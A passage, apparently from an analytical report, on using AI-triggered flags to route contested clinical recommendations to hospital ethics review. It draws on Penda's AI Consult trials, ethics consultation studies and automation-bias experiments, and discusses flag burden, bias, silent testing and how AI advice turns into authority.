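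*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design. An earlier version, which officers had to open themselves, reached only about 60% of visits. The developers then tried running the check when the officer sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. They also had to relax the rules for red flags, because the tool had been raising them for gaps in the patient's history that were real but too common for busy clinics to fix. An ethics trigger would face the same timing problem, because a family that has heard "we recommend stopping treatment" will not forget it when a flag appears an hour later.

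Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits in early 2025, when Penda had randomly given the tool to about half of its officers. Independent physicians reviewed the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. During the main study period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

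Those results came only after Penda worked on how its staff used the tool. In the first month, officers with the tool often left red flags unresolved, at nearly the same rate as colleagues who could not see the flags. Penda then appointed respected officers to coach the others and sent each officer a comparison with their peers. The share of visits that ended with a red flag fell to 20%, compared with 40% among officers without the tool. The median visit took 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, which is a reason to seek independent confirmation.

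*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test, a randomised trial of 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it.

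The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups were spread unevenly. One clinic, for example, contributed 24 patients without the tool and 329 with it. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, which is easy to misread because the decrease appears only after adjustment. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the broadcaster that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

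The trial did find better documentation and treatment plans. Six Kenyan family physicians graded the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better grade were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. The tool comments on the notes and the physicians graded the notes, so part of the gain may be in the writing rather than the care.

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red flags. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, followed it partly in 57%, and disregarded it in 23%. That 23% is far below the override rates for medication alerts, which can exceed 90%, but an officer who followed one suggestion out of four would count as following the advice partly. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer,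 told Michigan Public that she found the advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. She said a yellow flag prompted her to listen to a baby's heart, which led to the diagnosis of a heart defect.

AI Consult flags clinical errors rather than moral conflicts. It checks whether the history is complete and whether the diagnosis and medicines fit, and in Njeri's example a specialist could confirm that the flag was right. The trial also excluded adults who lacked the mental capacity to consent, who make up much of an ethics service's caseload. The trial therefore shows that staff will respond to a well-designed flag, but it provides no evidence that software can recognise a contested output.

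The clinics also tolerated far more flags than an ethics service could. Among officers who could not see the colours, 45% to 50% of visits would have started with a red flag. Penda could handle this many because whoever received a flag was already with the patient and could usually deal with it in a few minutes. A hospital could do the same by sending yellow flags to the treating doctor, as a prompt to ask what the patient wants, and reserving red flags for conflicts that this conversation has not settled or cannot settle.

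Penda's green tick would be harder to copy, and it is safer for an ethics trigger to show nothing when it raises no flag. Penda added the tick because officers were waiting to see whether a warning would appear, but the physicians who reviewed Penda's visits found treatment errors in 34% of those that ended in green for treatment. On an ethics trigger, a green tick would suggest that someone had checked for moral conflict. Under the 1% false-alarm rate in the table, 1,964 outputs a day would have no flag, and only four of them would be contested. The tick would nearly always be right, but mainly because contested outputs are rare, and it would mislead the doctors of those four patients.

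### Who gets flagged

Flags can fall unevenly on patients even when their total number looks manageable. Paediatrician Aleksandra Olszewski noticed during her training that ethics consultations seemed to involve minority patients unusually often. She and her colleagues compared 209 children who had an ethics consultation at one hospital between 2008 and 2019 with 836 similar children who did not. Relias Media's *Patients' Race, Insurance Status Affect Likelihood of Ethics Consult* reports that consultations were significantly more common among Black and Hispanic patients, those with public or no insurance, and those who used Spanish for their care. When the researchers considered these factors together, the difference remained significant for Black children, whose odds were about twice those of white children, and for children with public or no insurance.

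The study did not examine the causes. Olszewski told Relias Media that children in these groups may arrive sicker and receive more intensive care, which would produce more real dilemmas. Clinicians may also be quicker to call an ethicist when they are in conflict with a family they relate to less. In her hypothetical example, a family is not ready to agree to tests for brain death, and the team requests a consultation sooner than it might for a white family.

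*Timing of Ethics Consults Varies by Diagnosis, Language, and Ethnicity* reports a related pattern at another hospital, the University of California Irvine Medical Center, where timing differed by all three characteristics between 2017 and 2021. *Characterization of patients requiring inpatient hospital ethics consults* explains that the treating teams started these consultations. The records therefore reflect the staff's judgment as well as the patients' needs. Evidence of this kind is still scarce, and two hospitals are too few to show how common the pattern is.

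Past consultations are the obvious data for training a trigger, but a trigger trained on them would copy any disparity in when staff call an ethicist. For example, two groups of 1,000 patients might each have 20 real conflicts, with staff calling an ethicist for ten in one group and five in the other. Software that learned to reproduce those calls perfectly would find half the conflicts in the first group and a quarter in the second, yet it would get a perfect score when tested against past consultations. Removing race from the data would not fix this, because insurance, language and home address can stand in for it.

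If the first group really had twice as many conflicts, copying the pattern in these records would be fair, and forcing equal numbers of flags would hide some patients' problems. A hospital cannot tell which situation it is in from past consultations alone. Those records also leave out every dilemma for which nobody requested a consultation, and *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests* notes that staff have several reasons for not requesting one even when they recognise a dilemma.

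A better method is to have clinicians and ethicists read a random sample of cases, including ones that never led to a consultation, and mark which outputs are contested. Where the notes allow it, they should not see the patient's race or insurance. The hospital can then compare the share of real conflicts that the trigger catches in each group, which is more informative than the number of flags. Reviewers may share the biases of the staff who made the original calls, so the panel should include people from different professions and backgrounds.

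Whether a higher rate of flags harms a group depends on what happens after a flag. A consultation can give a family a hearing that it would not otherwise get. Olszewski warns that a consultation can also do harm if the ethicist hears only the clinical team's account.

### Testing a trigger in silence

A hospital can measure most of this before any clinician sees a flag, using a silent test that runs the trigger on live patients and only records its flags. Penda's version, which Korom and colleagues call shadow mode, ran for the officers without AI Consult, so the researchers could count the red flags those officers would have received and compare the two groups.

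For an ethics trigger with the 1% false-alarm rate, a two-week silent test would produce about 500 flags. At five minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 42 hours to judge which were correct. The results would show how many flags the trigger raises per day and what share are correct, overall and by ward or patient group.

Finding the conflicts that the trigger missed is much harder. If four of the 1,964 unflagged outputs are contested, a random sample of 500 would contain about one. If the reviewers found none, the true share could still be as high as 3 in 500, by a standard statistical rule. That would mean nearly 12 missed conflicts a day, so the trigger might be catching only 57% of contested outputs instead of 80%. The hospital can improve the estimate by sampling more heavily where conflicts are likely, such as among patients who cannot decide for themselves, and then correcting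 for the uneven sampling.

Hiding flags from staff during a test also raises a moral problem, because a patient may come to harm that a visible flag could have prevented. At Penda, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after being treated by an officer who could not see the flags. The tool had recorded several red flags recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs, and the researchers judged that the death might have been preventable if the officer had seen and followed them. An ethics trigger tested this way might likewise record a recommendation to withdraw treatment from a patient who had asked in writing for it to continue. The hospital cannot be expected to follow every flag before the test has shown whether they are reliable enough to act on, but it can have someone read the most serious ones every day, with authority to call the ward.

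A silent test cannot show how people will respond. Penda discovered only after the launch that heavy use slowed the tool until its advice arrived too late, and that officers often left red flags unresolved. After the silent test, a hospital should therefore try an ethics trigger on one or two wards, where it can track how many flags each role receives, how quickly staff respond and why they dismiss flags. It should decide beforehand what number of flags a day, and what percentage of wrong flags, would lead it to raise the threshold or switch the trigger off.

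## What happens after a flag

Suppose a trigger flags the pancreatic cancer case before the oncologist has discussed the recommendation with the patient. The third premise is that sending such a case to an ethics service leads to a better decision than the oncologist and patient would reach on their own. That depends partly on how the hospital runs the review.

### Who gets the flag and what it contains

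The oncologist should see the flag first, because a conversation with the patient may be enough. If they still disagree after, say, two working days, the flag goes to the ethicist on call.

Nurses and patients should be able to forward a flag, as well as the oncologist. *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2014) covers 62 requests for ethics consultation from three surgical intensive care units in Taiwan. Sixteen involved disagreement within the clinical team, and of those, nurses made 13 and attending physicians made three. Chen and colleagues suggest that the physicians may not have noticed the disagreement or seen it as a problem. If only the oncologist could forward or close a flag, a nurse who had heard the patient's objection could not pass it on.

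According to Relias Media, Memorial Sloan Kettering's consultation intake form listed the requester's contact details, the patient's clinical background, the ethical issue and the other staff involved. A flag on an AI output needs a more detailed record, because the software may give a different answer after an update or a new laboratory result. The table shows what that record might include.

| Entry | In the pancreatic cancer case |
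|---|---|
| Output | "Palliative care recommended", with the date, software version and stated confidence |
| Inputs | Scans, the two failed treatments, and the patient's general condition with the date of the last assessment |
| Values in conflict | A small chance of longer life against probable weeks of side effects |
| Patient's wishes | The patient's own words, who heard them and when |
| Oncologist's view | What the oncologist would advise without the software, and why |

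The dates of a patient's stated wishes matter as much as their content, because a patient who asked for aggressive treatment before a second drug failed may feel differently now. The entry on the patient's values is only a first draft, since whoever writes it may describe a considered choice as denial.

### Questions for other people

One flag can raise questions for several people. Kusterbeck describes another hypothetical case by Collins and his colleagues, in which an AI tool rates a patient at high risk of suicide and recommends a psychiatric hold. The primary care physician disagrees but worries about liability if the patient comes to harm.

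A psychiatrist who examines the patient can best judge the danger. The hospital's lawyer can say whether the law permits a hold and what the physician risks by ignoring the tool. This limits the choices but may not settle the matter, because the law can permit a hold without requiring one. The ethicist considers how much risk justifies detaining someone who wants to go home. If the tool often gives high scores to patients whom psychiatrists consider safe, the AI oversight committee should examine it.

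In the cancer case, the expected benefit of a third drug is a question for cancer specialists. Many hospitals have a tumour board, where surgeons, oncologists and other specialists agree on a treatment plan. *The role of artificial intelligence in postoperative clinical decision-making for pancreatic cancer* compared a language model's advice with such a board's decisions. If the board corrects an outdated assessment of the patient's condition, the dispute may end. The ethicist can request this check by telephone before arranging any meeting.

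### The consultation

The consultants in the Taiwanese study first gathered the relevant facts, then clarified the disputed concepts and the moral questions, identified a range of acceptable options, and helped the people involved agree on one.

In the cancer case, the ethicist would ask what the patient understands about the illness, what they hope the treatment will do and what would make them want to stop. A patient who wants to attend a wedding in six weeks may have a better chance of enjoying it without chemotherapy. Another may wrongly believe that palliative care means losing their oncologist, which the oncologist can correct. A third may understand the odds and still want the drug, and only in that case is there a conflict of values to resolve.

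The ethicist would also ask the oncologist how many similar patients benefit from the drug and whether it would be inappropriate or only unlikely to help. If it is only unlikely to help, the oncologist may prescribe it but must explain any refusal in terms the patient can dispute. If the oncologist calls it inappropriate, a second oncologist can check that judgment.

Nobody else decides for this patient while the patient is able to. If the patient becomes too confused, the hospital could use the procedure that Lin and colleagues describe at Kaohsiung Medical University Hospital. Staff there follow an advance directive if one exists. Otherwise they ask relatives what the patient would have chosen, given the patient's known values. The ethicist's notes from the earlier conversation would then be valuable evidence of the patient's wishes, because a son who wants his father to continue treatment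 may not be describing what his father wanted.

The patient decides whether to accept a treatment, and the oncologist decides whether to prescribe it. The ethicist makes neither decision but may suggest an option that neither has considered, such as a time-limited trial. *Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit* (Vicent, Salguero-Bodes and colleagues, 2026) describes these trials for machines that support the heart. Before treatment starts, the team sets goals for it, a time frame and criteria for reassessing it. Here the oncologist might offer two cycles of chemotherapy, a scan, and an agreement to stop if the tumour has grown or the patient can no longer get out of bed.

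Afterwards the ethicist writes a note in the patient's record. In a San Francisco trial, *Proactive Ethics Intervention to Improve Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Care*, the note had to cover the ethical issues, the steps taken, the options and the reasons considered, the outcome and the plan, according to the registry entry on Biotech Hunter. The ethicist also had to follow up and add a second note. For a flagged output, the ethicist might learn at follow-up that the patient stopped the drug after one cycle, or that nobody ever offered it.

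### Advice or a ruling

Ethics review is normally advisory, partly because the oncologist remains responsible for the treatment and will have to manage its side effects. A binding ruling on a contested recommendation would also have to choose one option, although ethics services often find several acceptable. It would then impose one set of values on a patient who may not share them, which is the same problem that made the software's recommendation contested.

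A committee with the power to make binding decisions would owe the patient notice, a hearing, written reasons and some form of appeal, all of which take time. Binding review would also give doctors who feared losing control of a case a reason to dismiss the flag early.

The case for binding review is strongest when the doctor agrees with the software's recommendation and the patient cannot object. An oncologist may ignore an ethicist's advice if it is optional, and an unconscious patient without relatives has nobody to object on their behalf. A hospital can protect such patients by making the review compulsory but its conclusion advisory. Kaohsiung's mandatory consultations work this way. The consultants seek a consensus between the family and the clinical team instead of issuing a verdict.

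A hospital could also let the ethicist pause an irreversible step for a fixed period, such as 48 hours, but not choose the treatment. This would protect a patient whose ventilator the team was about to switch off. It would not help the patient with cancer, because the software has recommended against a drug and a pause would only extend the time without it.

### Decisions that cannot wait

Some decisions must be made within minutes, before anyone can reach an ethicist. For example, a patient whose heart is failing may urgently need ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. The sensible default is the option that lets the team switch to the other later. If the software recommends against ECMO and the patient's wishes are unknown, the team can start it and stop later, but if they wait, the patient may die before the review. If the software recommends withdrawing a ventilator,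 the team can continue ventilation until the review. A valid refusal overrides this default, so a patient who has refused ECMO should not receive it.

The drawback of this default is that treatment is harder to stop than to start. Vicent and colleagues describe a "technological momentum" in which the discussion shifts from whether to escalate treatment to how long to continue it. Starting and stopping may be ethically equivalent, but families and staff seldom experience them that way. The team should therefore schedule the review when it starts treatment, perhaps for 48 hours later, and tell the family when it will happen.

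Other decisions only look urgent. The battery of an implanted defibrillator runs down gradually, and Vicent and colleagues argue that each replacement is a new decision that should take account of the patient's prognosis and preferences. Software that tracks the battery could prompt a conversation about these weeks before a replacement is due.

The patient with pancreatic cancer is growing weaker and can wait a few days but probably not a month. A slow review could leave them too ill for chemotherapy, which would settle the dispute in the software's favour. The hospital could promise a consultation within three working days. Meanwhile the team would treat symptoms and do the blood tests that chemotherapy requires, to keep both options open.

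Review can only happen afterward when no default keeps both choices open, as when two patients need the last intensive care bed at the same moment. The hospital needs allocation criteria before that happens, and the doctor needs to record the reasons for the choice. Vicent and colleagues suggest noting the severity of the illness, whether it is reversible, the expected benefit, the patient's preferences and the available resources. A later review cannot help the patient who did not get the bed, but it can help staff explain the decision to the family, and it may show that the criteria or the software's ranking should change.

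### Trials of ethics consultation

The best-known randomised trial of ethics consultation, published by Lawrence Schneiderman and his colleagues in 2003, supports the third premise for patients in intensive care. They recruited 551 adults in seven American hospitals whose treatment had already led to a conflict over values, and randomly assigned 278 to an ethics consultation and 273 to usual care. Of the doctors, nurses, patients and relatives interviewed, 87% agreed that the consultations had helped to address the conflict.

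The death rate did not differ significantly between the groups, but the patients who died had spent less time in hospital if their group was offered a consultation. Nanavaty's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* reports that they averaged 8.7 days in hospital and 6.5 on a ventilator, compared with 11.6 and 8.2 in the other group. The comparison covers only the patients who died (173 and 156, according to *Clinical ethics consultations*, a review of outcome studies). This weakens it, because randomisation made the full groups comparable, but not necessarily the patients who later died in each.

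Andereck, McGaughey, Schneiderman and colleagues (2013) tested something closer to an automatic trigger in *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*. They randomly assigned 384 patients at a San Francisco hospital who had been in intensive care for at least five days. An ethicist joined the care of 174 of them, whether or not anyone had noticed a conflict, and looked for open or hidden disagreements. Among patients who died, the average hospital stay was 23 days with the ethicist and 21 without. Time in intensive care was 11 days in both groups, and costs and satisfaction did not differ significantly either.

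The two trials are compatible if consultation helps only when there is a conflict to resolve. Suppose it shortens intensive care by 1.4 days for patients with a conflict, as in the 2003 trial, and does nothing for the others. If one in four of the San Francisco patients had a conflict, the average reduction would be about a third of a day, too small to detect in a trial with 108 deaths. Alternatively, the hospital may already have handled conflicts well, or the earlier result may have been partly luck. But if consultation does help only when there is a conflict, a trigger whose flags are correct only 7.5% of the time would waste most of the ethicist's effort.

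Chen and colleagues tested ethics consultations requested by staff, randomly assigning 33 of 62 patients to a consultation and 29 to usual care. With a consultation, 85% of cases ended in consensus about the goal of care, compared with 24% without one. The median hospital stay after the conflict arose was 7 days with a consultation and 21 days without one.

Both results probably exaggerate the benefit. Chen and colleagues counted a consensus in the consultation group if the team followed any option the ethicist had suggested, but in the other group only if the family and the team agreed. The groups also seem to have differed before the consultation. Their median total stays were 25 and 70 days, while their median stays after the conflict differed by only 14 days. Medians do not subtract exactly, but the ethicist is unlikely to have caused the rest of the 45-day gap.

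Reviews of this research reach different conclusions mainly because they include different kinds of evidence. *Outcomes of Ethics Consultations in Adult ICUs* (Au, Couillard and colleagues, 2018) combined 16 studies and found shorter stays in intensive care and more frequent consensus. In the studies that asked, 383 of 435 people found consultation helpful, while 113 of 431 reported stress or disagreed with the recommendations. Cochrane's *Can ethical case interventions improve healthcare?* (2019) included only four randomised trials, with 1,165 patients, and rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. In the one trial that measured satisfaction, 75% of patients and relatives were satisfied with consultation and 84% without it, though the difference was not statistically significant.

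Cochrane also found no trials that measured patients' quality of life or their involvement in decisions, the outcomes that matter most for contested recommendations. A shorter stay before death is a good result for someone who did not want more treatment. But for the patient with pancreatic cancer, a successful consultation might lead to more treatment, which would have counted as a failure in the trials. An ethicist could also produce a consensus by wearing down the patient. So there is moderate evidence that consultation helps people reach a decision once a conflict exists, but almost none that the decision fits the patient better.

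### No trial of an AI trigger

No published trial appears to have tested ethics review triggered by an AI output. The nearest trial on the software side is Wilson, Ramar and colleagues' *Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tool on Palliative Care Referral*, which tested a Mayo Clinic system that increased timely palliative care referrals. Their protocol, *Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling*, describes a plan to introduce the tool in stages in 12 nursing units, with a palliative care specialist reviewing the patients it identified. Unlike an ethics reviewer handling a contested recommendation, that specialist reads records for signs of unmet need and does not have to settle a dispute.

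Benoit, De Pauw and colleagues (2024), in *Coaching doctors to improve ethical decision-making in adult hospitalized patients*, came closer on the ethical side, and people raised the flags. At Ghent University Hospital in Belgium, doctors and nurses in ten departments could use an electronic alert to mark a patient whose treatment they thought excessive. A patient counted as flagged once two of them had marked that patient. The alert went to the doctor in charge and to psychologists coaching the department's doctors in making ethical decisions as a team.

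Staff flagged only 125 of 7,254 patients, although the researchers needed 605 flagged patients. Among flagged patients who had no order limiting resuscitation or intubation at the start, 11 of 37 in coached departments received one, compared with 9 of 46 in other departments. Benoit and colleagues report an odds ratio of 4.24 with a confidence interval from 4.21 to 4.27, which is implausibly narrow for 83 patients, and the raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.7. Flagged patients in coached departments also died sooner, though about 85% of each group had died within a year. They may have been spared unwanted treatment or been sicker to begin with. The low number of flags suggests that software could find patients whom staff do not report, but it does not show whether reporting them would help.

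A useful trial would randomly assign correctly flagged cases to ethics review or to a conversation with the treating doctor alone, and then ask patients or relatives whether the care matched the patient's goals. Because cases in both groups would be flagged, the trial would separate the effect of the review from that of the flag.

### Whether ethicists can judge AI outputs

Ellen Fox, who led the national survey of American ethics services, says in *Ethicists have more evidence that consults are effective but outcomes inconsistent* that in many organisations some people who perform consultations lack the core competencies to do them well. AI adds to what ethicists need to know. Collins and his colleagues think it would help ethicists to understand how to judge training data, how regulators evaluate AI systems before approval, how their own hospital chooses AI tools, and what those tools can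 and cannot do, though Collins does not expect ethicists to become technical experts.

Reviewers of a contested output most need to know what the software learned to predict. If the cancer software learned from the choices of past oncologists, a confidence of 0.95 means only that oncologists would usually recommend palliative care here. An ethicist who reads it as a 95% chance that palliative care is right for this patient may press the patient to accept a common opinion as fact. The AI oversight committee could add a sentence to every flag stating what the software learned to predict.

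In a third hypothetical case from Collins's group, two physicians disagree about a diagnosis and the AI system supports one of them. Collins asks whether the system's answer should break the tie. A sensible ethicist would first find out whether the physician who agrees with the system had already seen its answer, because then the two opinions may not be independent.

Ethicists may also use AI. A busy consultant might ask a language model to summarise the record and draft the note. If the same model wrote the recommendation, its summary may underplay whatever the recommendation did. The summary could reduce the patient's wish for more treatment to half a sentence, and the ethicist would then find little conflict to discuss. Klugman told Kusterbeck that AI is also less likely than a human ethicist to challenge the clinician.

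Byrnes and Robinson (2024), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI*, object that programs giving ethical guidance would be black boxes, so staff could not explain or justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. A hospital can reduce this risk by having ethicists talk with the patient, read the original notes and write down their initial view before opening any AI summary.

### Correcting the trigger

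Each review also provides evidence about the trigger, if someone records it in a usable form. Many services have a database for this, but the data can be difficult to use, as Kusterbeck (2025) describes in *Ethics Consult Trends Reveal the Best Targets for Education*. Researchers at Michigan Medicine had to read 170 consultations individually to classify them because the hospital stored them as narrative reports. Krohmal, the MedStar ethicist, says that different ethicists often put the same consultation in different categories. His service tried several systems and decided that the extra ten minutes or so per case were better spent on teaching.

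A hospital that only wants to correct its trigger can ask simpler questions. The ethicist could record whether there was a real conflict of values, whether the team already knew about it, and which entry on the flag was wrong or missing. If 30 of 50 flags rest on outdated assessments of patients' condition, the software should request a new assessment before it flags anyone. If the team already knew about most of the conflicts, the flags are accurate but not very useful.

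Changes to the treatment plan are a poor measure of success, because a consultation that confirms the original plan can still show the patient that someone listened. A trigger tuned to produce changes would flag cases in which ethicists tend to disagree with doctors and stop flagging those in which they agree for good reasons.

Ordinary consultation requests can reveal conflicts that the trigger missed, which reviews of flagged cases cannot. Suppose that in one year 40 consultations involve an AI output and the trigger had flagged 25 of them. The other 15 are known misses, and an ethicist can check each record for what should have raised the flag. The trigger's true catch rate is probably lower than 25 in 40, because some conflicts are neither flagged nor raised in a request.

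## How advice turns into authority

Even a well-run review leaves the decision to the oncologist and the patient, but the software may already have influenced them by then. A recommendation of palliative care can keep them from discussing third-line chemotherapy, even if the product's label calls the software a decision aid.

### Judging a tool by its effect

A decision aid becomes an authority when its output determines which options people consider, or when departing from that output is burdensome. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*. Decision support supplies information and leaves the clinician's own assessment and choices substantially unchanged, while software with "effective decision influence" changes which options clinicians consider, how they rank them, or whom they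 regard as eligible for treatment. Leivaditis and colleagues would match safeguards to this influence, so an advisory tool that routinely determines eligibility would face stricter requirements.

Surgical risk scores can turn from advice into authority unnoticed. If a score predicts a 20% chance of dying around the time of an operation, whether the operation is worthwhile still depends on the patient's prospects without it, the alternatives and what the patient wants. Yet a "high risk" patient can come to be treated as "not a candidate" without anyone weighing these factors. No clinician then overrides the score, because the operation is never discussed.

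In *Automation complacency*, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) use the term "decision substitution" for tools that vendors sell as support but busy clinicians use as a replacement for their own judgment. In their example, software classifies a patient who cannot walk on level ground as able to go home with physical therapy. The patient's building has stairs at the entrance and more stairs up to the bedroom, but the software does not have this information. A nurse who knows about the stairs could correct the plan, but only if she has the time and the standing.

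The effort needed to reject a recommendation influences clinicians even when they know every option. If accepting it takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation and a call to a senior colleague, many tired doctors will accept it.

The definition is harder to apply to a tool that everyone follows because it is usually right. Suppose software suggests drug doses for patients with kidney disease and is right for 95 patients out of 100. One doctor checks every dose, accepts the 95 correct ones and catches four of the five mistakes. Another accepts all 100 without looking. Their acceptance rates are 96% and 100%, but the software is an authority only for the second doctor, who considers no other dose. A hospital can learn more from how each doctor handled the five wrong doses than from the overall rates. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Over-Relying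 on Reliance* that acceptance and reliance rates often fail to capture when a tool is useful.

Because contested recommendations have no clear errors to count, such as wrong doses, the closest substitute is to check whether patients with different values receive different treatments. In the earlier example, a panel split 18 to 7 over the situation shared by 100 patients. If those patients divided as the physicians did, about 28 would choose the less popular option. If only two receive it, the software is probably settling the choice, even if doctors say they decide for themselves.

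### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers usually measure automation bias by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The first 10 suggestions from a supposed AI product were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

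| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The product was simulated and made mistakes in 30% of the later cases, so the figures do not show how often this happens in a real clinic.

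Training physicians in the limits of AI does not remove the problem. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe a trial of physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The 44 participants diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the physicians with error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the planted errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the other three. NEJM Clinician's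 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that about 70% of each group chose to consult the AI.

In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 recommendations, 11 of them wrong, and were told after every case whether the recommendation had been right. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. They reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, so some of them had doubts and accepted the advice anyway. Nurses do not normally make such diagnoses alone, and the researchers did not verify anyone's credentials.

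Physicians can also fail to learn from results that contradict the software. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictional patients whom an AI had labelled as either highly or barely sensitive to a new drug. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated ones. Although the physicians saw each patient's outcome, they treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50. Following the label at first was reasonable, since the physicians had no other information, but it led them to try the drug less often on the second group and so see less evidence that the label was wrong.

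Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice overturned an assessment that had been right. To describe how far advice moves a person, researchers in this field often use the weight of advice,

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

where I is the initial estimate, A the advice and F the final answer. A pathologist who first says 30%, reads 50% on the screen and settles on 40% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate had almost as much influence as the expert's own. That is not necessarily a bias, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates is sensible, and the experts' overall accuracy improved.

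Some of this effect may have little to do with machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as AI. Wrong advice reduced clinicians' accuracy whichever label it carried. Clinicians in real practice may also be less compliant than these experiments suggest. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, a statistical test detected no difference between the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help and those of physicians who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial did not plant wrong advice, so it does not show how those physicians would have responded to it.

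### Time, blame and lost skill

Time pressure makes it harder to depart from an AI's output. When the pathology experts had to hurry, they accepted wrong advice about as often, but they relied on the software more and made larger errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar effect of effort in an experiment where 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work.

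Fear of blame could lead clinicians either to check an AI's advice or to defer to it. Leivaditis and colleagues cite a survey in which 66.0% of the American public and 57.3% of physicians held the clinician responsible for an error made with AI's help, which gives doctors a reason to check. But if a patient comes to harm after an override, the record will show that the doctor rejected advice that might have helped, whereas a doctor who accepts the recommendation can at least point to it. The hypothetical physician who doubted an AI's call for a psychiatric hold had this worry. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the question of who would be liable for AI errors remains largely unaddressed.

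Clinicians also need enough skill to recognise when they should depart from the AI's recommendation. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) mentions research documenting a loss of proficiency among endoscopists who worked with AI-assisted colonoscopy. Leivaditis and colleagues found little long-term evidence in heart and lung surgery and call deskilling a research priority. Their worry about trainees is still plausible, since a surgeon who has always seen the software's answer first may never learn to form one independently. For contested recommendations, the skill at risk is asking patients what they want and explaining the options, which the experiments on diagnosis do not measure.

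### What a missing flag suggests

An ethics trigger can add to the software's authority. If a hospital flags contested recommendations, staff may take the unflagged ones as approved.

The best evidence comes from warnings on news headlines. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some saw warnings on half of the false headlines, and the others saw no warnings. Compared with people who saw no warnings, those who did found the tagged headlines slightly less believable and the untagged ones more believable. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found a similar effect with images in two experiments with 11,044 people. When only some AI-generated images were labelled, the unlabelled ones seemed more authentic.

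Pennycook and colleagues show mathematically that this inference can be rational, because a missing warning is weak evidence that a checker found nothing wrong. The same is true of ethics flags. In the earlier example of 2,000 outputs a day, 20 of them contested, a trigger that misses four of the 20 cuts the contested share of unflagged outputs from 1% to 0.2%, so a doctor would be right to feel reassured. If the trigger catches only four, the share falls to about 0.8%, and the doctor has almost no reason to feel safer.

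A weak trigger can therefore do harm. Suppose that doctors without a trigger notice 10 of the 20 contested outputs a day. A trigger that catches eight leaves 12 for the doctors to find. If they stay as alert as before, they notice six of these, and the total rises to 14. If they relax and notice only one in ten, the total is about nine, which is worse than having no trigger. In general, if the trigger catches a share s and doctors used to notice a share v, the hospital loses ground when doctors notice less than

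(v − s) / (1 − s)

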